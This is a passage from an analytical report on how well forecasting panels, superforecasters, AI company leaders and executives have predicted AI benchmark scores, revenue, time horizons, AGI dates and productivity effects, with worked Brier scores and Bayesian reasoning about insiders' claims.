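The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made after it were about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other in the overall median. Asking a single forecaster in either period would have produced a worse answer than the table suggests.

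Forecasters' clearest miss among the benchmarks was Cybench. Based on the few dozen explanations they left, Epoch AI thinks many forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed and ignored the trend in the scores. Some also thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

The revenue question matters most for investors, and even a crowd of AI enthusiasts made a forecast that was too low by almost half. The starting figure they saw was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and threefold annual growth, at the high end of what many of them assumed, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about a fifth of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the trend that forecasters were extending.

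Forecasters also judged their own uncertainty less well on revenue than on RE-Bench. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, so if they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges would contain it. The answer fell inside 87% of the ranges on RE-Bench but only 58% on revenue. Only about a third of participants gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

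The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the rating of models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for the rating covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the results are no evidence that people who could forecast benchmark scores could also forecast the consequences of those scores.

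### Do different kinds of specialist disagree?

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts monthly and is due to continue for three years. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The public group is weighted to match the US population, but it may be better informed than the country as a whole because it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies.

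In the first three rounds, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the median expert predicted that people would use generative AI during 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public predicted 10%. Most of these questions won't be resolved for years, so it is too early to call the public's slower forecasts mistakes.

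Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists hardly differed in their forecasts. The Institute compared each pair of groups on every question with a clear direction of progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 even if the groups agreed perfectly. This goes against the common assumptions that economists are sceptical about AI progress and that people in the industry are overly optimistic.

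Some groups had around 70 people, and opinions varied widely within every group, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences between them. Only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel provides little evidence about insiders. Still, a board that chooses an economist over a computer scientist hoping for a more sober forecast is probably choosing on the wrong basis.

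Individual experts disagreed widely. When asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, the most confident quarter of experts said at least 81% and the least confident quarter said 30% or less. OpenAI's agents gave that help in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. An executive who consults only one expert therefore learns mostly that person's opinion, rather than what experts in general think.

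Superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of LEAP's experts in 69% of comparisons, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%. They did not expect less progress than experts in every case, and their forecasts of time horizons in 2026 are one exception.

A correction to LEAP's results also shows the risk of relying on second-hand survey reports. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Readers noticed that panel members had instead predicted what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that this scenario best matched reality among those offered. Somebody who is 99% sure that 23% of the panel will choose it and somebody who is only 51% sure would both answer 23%, so the answer isn't a probability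 that the scenario will happen. A scenario can also be the best match without coming true. The Institute corrected its wording in November 2025, but a manager who had already copied the original sentence into a board paper would have had no reason to check it again.

### Forecasters against a trend line

In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a forecast that continued the recent rate of change, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

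The choice of questions partly explains this result. Many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of a weapon, and a rule that predicts more of the same is hard to beat on such questions. The result covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have won on the AI questions alone. A trend line would surely have missed Minerva's jump on MATH from 7% to 50%.

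Time horizons are a better test for AI because METR has measured them repeatedly. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and the 80% horizons are shorter because the standard is stricter. In April and May 2026, LEAP's members predicted the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

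| | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | 8-hour horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | about 7 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | about 7 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | about 8 months | 2037 |
| Trend line | 5.8 hours | 4.3 months | early 2027 |

The last row is what the panel could have got from a calculator. In January 2026 METR (2026) had estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The survey opened 255 days before the end of the year, so the trend gives

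1.5 × 2^(255/131) ≈ 5.8 hours.

This doubling time comes from 50% horizons, but the 80% figures had been rising at a similar pace. In August 2025, GPT-5 had the longest 80% horizon, at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Going from 25 minutes to 1.5 hours by April 2026 implies a doubling about every 138 days. All three groups therefore expected progress to slow sharply.

Both forecasts soon looked too low. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the whole year and about 20 minutes short of the experts'. People who answered in the survey's last three days could have seen this result, which makes the low medians a little more surprising.

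The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is a 50% horizon, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts of 80% horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio applied to the November figure, the 80% horizon would be about five hours, well above every group's median and not far below the trend line. This conversion is rough because the November figure comes from newer, harder tasks and the ratio may differ between models.

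The exact horizon lengths also depend on how METR handles its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the gap between 3.4 and 5.8 hours. For planning, the speed of the trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

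LEAP's experts had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts' forecasts were too low, but by less than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them.

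### Which trend line?

When forecasters extend a trend, their choice of starting year can matter as much as their expertise. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025 and now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few more because recent progress might have been faster. Using only the years since 2023, when the doubling time was 131 days, would have given about 40 hours.

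In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. As of November, METR's estimate of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed its tasks and six weeks of the year remained. Still, a specialist with a good record seems to have overreacted to one noisy measurement, as people did when they forecast FrontierMath results after seeing o3's score.

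Non-specialists could have done quite well here by using the old trend and the recent one as the two ends of the likely range. For the end of 2026, that gives roughly 20 to 40 hours. The method requires only a measure that someone has tracked for several years and a willingness to widen the range if the measure changes, so people can use it without understanding how the models work. It would have done worse on AI companies' revenue in 2025, which grew faster than the trend that forecasters had in mind, and it can't be used for questions with no history.

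### Near-term accuracy and longer-term beliefs

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the short-term scores didn't show whose long-term views to trust.

AI Digest's survey found much the same for timelines. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is negligible on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median participant expected such machines in 2030 and that the group was about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. But people with later dates forecast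 the same benchmarks about as well, so the scores don't favor 2030 over a later date such as 2045. Forecasters can agree on the coming year's test scores while disagreeing about whether those scores bring AGI closer.

Experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The panel's forecasts have been too low on some near-term measures, but nobody knows how much earlier the AGI date should be, if at all. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

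None of this evidence includes separate scores for executives or investors, although LEAP includes some industry leaders and a few investors may have answered AI Digest's survey. The tournament's public sample is an imperfect stand-in, because a chief executive has staff, advisers and more reason to get the answer right. Superforecasters are a worse one, since few executives have spent years having their probabilities graded. The tournament does suggest that being educated and intelligent isn't enough, and that practice and a willingness to start from the trend can make up for much of what a non-specialist doesn't know.

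An investment committee could easily test its own forecasts. Each member could write down the time horizon and developer revenue they expect in six months. The committee could also record what a simple trend line predicts for the same date, then compare the errors when the figures come out. A few rounds would be far too few to identify the best forecaster, but they could be enough to show whether the committee is always wrong in the same direction.

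## AI timelines from company leaders and investors

Executives and investors probably hear more predictions from AI company leaders than from forecasting panels. These leaders have seen unreleased models, which few panel members have, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. They rarely give probabilities, so their predictions usually can't be given Brier scores, but anyone can still compare what they said, and when, with what happened.

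### Seven dated predictions

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, made the predictions below between December 2024 and March 2025. The outcomes are as of early December 2026.

| Leader and date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | No lab would reach AGI in 2025 | Right |
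| Hassabis, January 2025 | A solution to a Millennium Prize Problem within 12 to 18 months | A rival, OpenAI, found one about two months late |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
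| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong on timing; later right at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code in 12 months | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months |

Musk wrote on X that it was "increasingly likely that AI will superset the intelligence of any single human" by the end of 2025. He seems to have meant that AI would do everything any one person can do, and more, which did not happen. In January 2026 the best public model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, so it failed more often than not on longer tasks that skilled programmers could finish, even though programming was one of the things AI did best. In the same post, Musk gave a probability of about 100% that AI will exceed all humans combined by 2030. If that doesn't happen, a forecast of 100% gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

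Hassabis said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025) that he didn't expect any lab to reach AGI that year. He was right, but most forecasters agreed with him, so he deserves only a little credit. Altman's prediction will be hard to grade even in 2029, because he said "probably" and people disagree about what AGI means.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei gave a number and a deadline for his prediction about code, but he made it harder to check by not saying whether he meant the world's code or Anthropic's. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its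 design was secure.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets Amodei's prediction more charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. In September 2025, as the prediction's six-month deadline arrived, Amodei put Claude's share of that code at "70, 80, 90%". He later told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked again, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood, an AI safety research organization, estimated at about that time that AI wrote roughly half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs. Including single-use scripts would have brought the share closer to 90%.

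Later figures from Anthropic varied by source. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, an engineer at the company, saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of its code. The company's own figure for May was lower, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code merged that month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) included the 90% figure in its coverage of Anthropic's share-sale filing.

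If these numbers all count the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 19 months after Amodei spoke, well past the six months he predicted. However, Claude's share was in the low single digits in February 2025, and an executive who dismissed the prediction as hype and planned for AI to write 10% of Anthropic's code would have been much further off by 2026.

Casual remarks overstated the share at least twice. Redwood recommends trusting Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, over Amodei's statements in interviews, because a company has more ways to catch a false statement before it publishes a document. Securities filings should also be more reliable than interviews, since investors can sue over false statements in them.

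The prediction looks much less accurate as a claim about the whole industry. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 17.8% carried a visible sign that an AI agent had made them. The true share must be higher, because many programmers use AI without leaving a sign, but nobody has shown that it is close to 90%.

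AI writing 90% of the code does not mean that engineers get ten times as much done. Redwood guessed that the gain at that level would be less than twofold, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Anthropic has since reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though The Decoder (2026) calls the real productivity gain unclear. An investor who wants to know what AI is worth to a software company needs to ask about finished products or costs rather than the amount of code.

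In January 2026, when Anthropic had probably not yet reached 90%, Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work.

### Records that include the successes

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, going back to 1950. Elon Musk made six of them, more than anyone else, including a million robotaxis by 2020 and a car that would drive itself across the United States in 2017. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. Rodney Brooks thought the era of deep learning would be over by 2020, and Hubert Dreyfus underestimated chess programs in the 1960s.

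Keenable included only failed predictions, so the list can't show how often people who make predictions about AI are too optimistic. Somebody with six entries could have made six predictions or 600. The list probably also favours pessimists, because people who expect a breakthrough often say when, while people who doubt it seldom name a date by which it won't have happened, so they can rarely be proved wrong. When forecasting panels gave numbers and deadlines for AI benchmarks, they were too cautious more often than too optimistic.

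Lists of failed predictions leave out successes, but leaders can also be selective, mentioning only the predictions that came true. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both things happened, but he was recalling the predictions after the fact and didn't mention any that had failed.

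A fair record must include every prediction in its original wording. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the venture investor Nathan Benaich, comes close. Each edition since 2018 has ended with up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its authors grade in the following edition. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

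Many of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, and getting half of those right could take skill, so the 48% should not be compared with a coin toss. But because the predictions did not include probabilities, readers cannot tell how unlikely the forecasters thought the events were, or whether their confidence was justified.

In the predictions from 2018 to 2024, they scored 75% on what AI companies and their customers would do and 63% on research, counting partly correct predictions as half. They scored only 38% on investment, which is surprising for an investor, but there were only four such predictions. If the difference is real, a plausible reason is that a few people can call off a deal at the last minute, while research depends on the work of thousands.

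Many of the predictions that missed came true later. In 2021 the forecasters predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of AGI research, and a year later they graded this a miss. They were also too early in expecting somebody to spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. Some investors can wait for a prediction to come true, but a fund that has borrowed money or promised to return investors' money by a certain date may not be able to. Other predictions got the direction wrong. The forecasters expected investment in humanoid robots to dwindle in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

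In State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the authors grade their own predictions and give a reason for each grade, but some grades look generous. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The best accuracy was then 90.88%. They counted the prediction as correct based on a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which met neither condition. One of their nine open predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027", without a definition, which leaves a lot of freedom in how to grade it.

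### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous math problems. By January 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them. That month Hassabis told the German newspaper Die Zeit to expect another solution within a year to a year and a half, according to the page for *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The longer estimate ran to July 2026. Press reports suggested that DeepMind was working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds.

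Later in 2025, LEAP's organisers asked their panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his much higher forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

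Mayland began by checking what would count as a solution. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must accept it. The institute took seven years from publication with the one problem solved so far. For a solution to count by the end of 2027, it would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland thought this so unlikely that he lowered his estimate for 2027 to 2%, without needing to judge how good AI was at mathematics.

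When forecasting for 2030, the panel member wasn't sure whether AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks were a useful guide to problems that take years of thought. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, so he had to decide "whether the CEO of Google DeepMind is a serious person or not". He also imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and looked for the most likely reason. Since AI was only going to improve, he thought he was more likely to be underestimating it. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was surprised that other panel members' forecasts were so much lower, and guessed that some had never seen Hassabis's statement and that the prize rules had put others off.

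On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, using several million dollars of computing, and another model then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check. Less than two weeks earlier, Brown University (2026) had reported that its mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had teamed up with DeepMind, was still using AI to search for a blow-up.

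Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

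Hassabis was therefore right about what AI would soon be able to do, though he spoke about two months too early. If he meant that DeepMind would get there first, he was wrong. An investor would have been right to take his statement as a sign of fast progress, but wrong to buy shares in Google's parent company because its laboratory seemed to be ahead in mathematics.

He may also have been lucky. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI. OpenAI also admits that it took up the problem because of rumours that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. They had actually solved some closely related problems, and the parties disagree about who deserves credit for what. Without that strategy and those rumours, the solution might have come much later.

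The answer to LEAP's question now depends more on the prize rules than on the mathematics. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has said it won't claim the Navier–Stokes prize. The Clay Institute called the Riemann proof historic but is withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Neither solution can complete the prize's two-year wait before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no.

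Mayland's 2% will then have a Brier score of 0.0004, which is close to perfect. But a board that read it as a 2% chance of AI solving such a problem by 2027 would have been badly wrong, because AI solved two in 2026. For 2030, if the institute accepts either solution in time, Mayland's 40% will score 0.36 and the panel's median of about 20% will score 0.63. Both are worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score, though Mayland's attention to Hassabis would have helped.

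### How much to believe an interested insider

Mayland had to decide how far one statement from an interested person should change his mind. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. Let p be the probability that someone gives a prediction before hearing the leader make it. Let a be the chance that the leader would make the prediction if it were going to come true, and b the chance that the leader would make it anyway if it weren't. After hearing it, the listener should believe it with probability

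p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that a laboratory will solve some famous problem within 18 months, and then the head of the laboratory says that it will. If this leader would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the new probability is

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14%.

So the statement has barely changed the probability. If the leader were more careful, and would say so 80% of the time when it was true but only 20% of the time when it was false, the same calculation would give 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%.

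The difference comes from the ratio of a to b, which is 1.5 for the promotional leader and 4 for the careful one. The careful leader stays silent about more of the breakthroughs that do happen, but their predictions are stronger evidence. A leader who would promise success whatever the evidence has a ratio of 1, so investors can ignore the promise.

Mayland didn't present his forecast in these terms, but we can estimate the ratio he used. If he would have said about 20% without Hassabis's statement, like the rest of the panel, then going to 40% implies a ratio of about 2.6, which puts Hassabis between the two imaginary leaders. The true ratio might have been lower, because Mayland had other reasons for his optimism, or higher, because some of the panel had already taken the statement into account.

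Estimating a and b is the hard part in practice. A list of a leader's failed predictions isn't enough, because b also depends on how often the leader could have made a false prediction but didn't. Few people have kept such a record for anyone. A listener can still try several plausible values, and if investing makes sense at both 14% and 31%, the exact ratio doesn't matter.

Agreement among AI leaders is weaker evidence than the same number of independent predictions, because the leaders read the same research and raise money from many of the same investors. They might well say the same thing whether or not it was true. If four promotional leaders made the same prediction independently, with a ratio of 1.5 each, the investor's 10% would rise to 36%. At the other extreme, if three of them would simply repeat whatever the first one said, hearing all four should raise it only to 14%.

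Statements that go against a leader's interests deserve more weight. For example, heise online's *Nobel Prize winner* reports that Hassabis called AI overrated in the short term at a conference in London. If a leader would admit to a problem 30% of the time when it existed and 3% of the time when it didn't, an admission would be ten times as likely if the problem were real, and should raise an investor's estimate of its probability from 10% to 53%. Hassabis's remark may be weaker evidence than this, because Google can pay for AI from its other businesses, and doubts about the hype may do more harm to rivals that depend on investors.

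### What current AGI dates mean

In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares what the company's staff and the American public expect by 2030. The table compares these with the LEAP medians that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May.

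| Who | When | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Legg | 65% chance before 2028 | AI can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can |
| LEAP experts | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| LEAP superforecasters | Median 2047, on the same condition | Same as for LEAP experts |
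| Anthropic staff | 91% of those who responded expect it by 2030 | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery |
| US adults | 39% expect it by 2030 | Same as for Anthropic staff |

Definitions could explain much of the gap between Legg and LEAP. Legg's AGI has to think about as well as a typical person, whereas LEAP's has to match the best tenth of lawyers, engineers and accountants. LEAP's also has to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. Both forecasts would be right if Legg's version arrived in 2027 and LEAP's a decade or more later.

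Hassabis's date is harder to explain this way because his standard is at least as demanding. He has proposed testing whether an AI that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most professionals in the top tenth of their field couldn't do that. Hassabis and the median LEAP expert therefore seem to disagree about the pace of progress, with dates roughly 20 years apart.

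LEAP's dates are also later than they look, because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the year by which AGI would have arrived with 50% probability, and 2065 as the year for 75%. The overall chance of AGI is then about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it passes 50% in about 2057. This is only approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

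Hassabis's predicted date for AGI has moved closer. In a 2025 interview with Wired, he put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at "maybe 50%". In 2026 he said it was achievable by 2030, and by October his estimate was two or three years. But he also told Wired that DeepMind, which started in 2010, had begun as roughly a 20-year mission, so his latest date is only a year or two ahead of the original schedule. People who expected AGI much later may find that impressive, though the forecast has yet to be tested.

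Anthropic polled its staff and the public in August and found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about how fast it would improve. Showing directors another demonstration of a current model may therefore do little to change their timelines. The staff who chose to respond may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

The survey fits poorly with MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the makers of a technology are less sure of it than committed users are. Anthropic's staff make the technology and appear very sure of it. But many of them are also committed users and shareholders, and a comparison with the general public can't show whether outside investors in AI are even more sure.

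### How forecasts and funding affect each other

Leaders' timelines often reach investors directly. At the AI Ascent summit in 2026, Hassabis told a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital why he thought AGI was achievable by 2030 (ChainCatcher, 2026). Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave the "90%-plus" figure for code on the investment podcast Invest Like the Best, according to TechSpot. But in a conversation at Stanford's business school, Hassabis recalled that people were "quite confused" when he pitched DeepMind to venture capitalists in 2010 with a plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026).

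Press reports tend to drop the qualifications from executives' claims. When Amodei told Benioff that his prediction had come true on many teams but not uniformly, journalists reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood blames Amodei more than the journalists, because he had first said that the prediction was "absolutely true" and never clearly took it back. An investor who read only the headlines in October 2025 would have believed the 90% claim at least seven months before it seems to have become true.

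Some investors, such as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who built a fund around his own timeline, invest very large sums based on such forecasts. Their money can then shorten the timeline, a process Amodei described to the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that better methods cut the cost of a given level of AI about fourfold a year, but developers put the savings into smarter models because those are worth more, and their spending on models had been rising about tenfold a year.

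If both of Amodei's rates continued, the effective computing behind the best models would grow by 4 × 10 = 40 times a year, or 1,600 times in two years. If investors paid for no increase and only the methods improved, the same growth would take a little over five years. Anyone who bases an AGI date on the faster rate is therefore also predicting that investors will keep paying for more computing.

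This calculation is crude. Better methods also come from expensive research, so progress on them would probably slow too if the money stopped growing. Spending also can't rise tenfold a year for long, because a developer that spent $1 billion this year would have to spend $1 trillion three years later. Anyone whose timeline assumes the recent trend will continue needs to explain where the money will come from.

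The Navier–Stokes proof is a much smaller example of the same effect. OpenAI heard a rumour that competitors had solved a Millennium Prize Problem and believed it enough to spend several million dollars on its own attempt. The rumour wasn't quite true, but OpenAI had a solution within weeks.

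## Executive surveys compared with controlled trials

Executives who buy AI for a company don't need to predict when AGI will arrive to judge whether the product helps. They are close to the work, and people should be able to learn from experience whether a tool suits a task. But surveys only record what executives believe about AI's effects. Checking those beliefs requires comparing similar work done with and without AI.

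### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of them, and the funding came from a public research council, a foundation and a Stanford University programme, not from AI vendors.

Although 69% of the executives' companies used AI, 89% of executives reported that it had no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on the number of jobs. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%. Over the next three years, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, about five times as much, and to reduce jobs by 0.7%.

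"No effect" may often have meant an effect too small to notice. Sales per employee change for many reasons, so an executive whose company gained 1% from AI over three years would have struggled to find the gain in the accounts.

The expected productivity gain of 1.4% is also a rough estimate, because executives chose from five broad answers and the researchers counted "more than 5%" as 7.5%. About 12% of executives chose that answer. If they expected 20%, the average would be about 2.9%, so a minority of executives could be expecting a very large gain.

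Yotzov and colleagues support these expectations by showing that executives on their panels forecast their own companies' sales and employment well. In their charts of results against forecasts, the slope is 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment, so when two companies' forecasts differed by ten percentage points, their results differed by about five on average. The forecasts were right in direction but too extreme, at least partly because survey answers are noisy. Executives have also forecast sales many times and learned the results, whereas few have seen how a three-year forecast about AI turned out.

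*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents at companies using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the coming year, up from 32%.

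Forecasting panels made the opposite mistake about benchmarks, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. People can easily make both mistakes, because a model can improve in months while a company takes much longer to reorganise its work. Someone may be right that a new model is impressive but wrong to expect job cuts within a year.

The average also hides differences between companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 750 executives, found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces while smaller ones expected modest growth. The two studies share a co-author at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, so they aren't fully independent.

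### Executives and their staff

Yotzov and colleagues also put their questions to about 3,000 US employees. Their headline comparison is between these employees and executives in all four countries, but comparing them with US executives alone is fairer.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
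| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

US executives expect more than twice the productivity gain that employees do, and the two groups disagree about whether AI will add or remove jobs. Executives have an advantage in predicting the effect on jobs because they decide whom to hire, but employees may know more about how well the tools work. US executives use AI for 1.7 hours a week and employees for 1.8, so a lack of first-hand use can't explain much of the gap.

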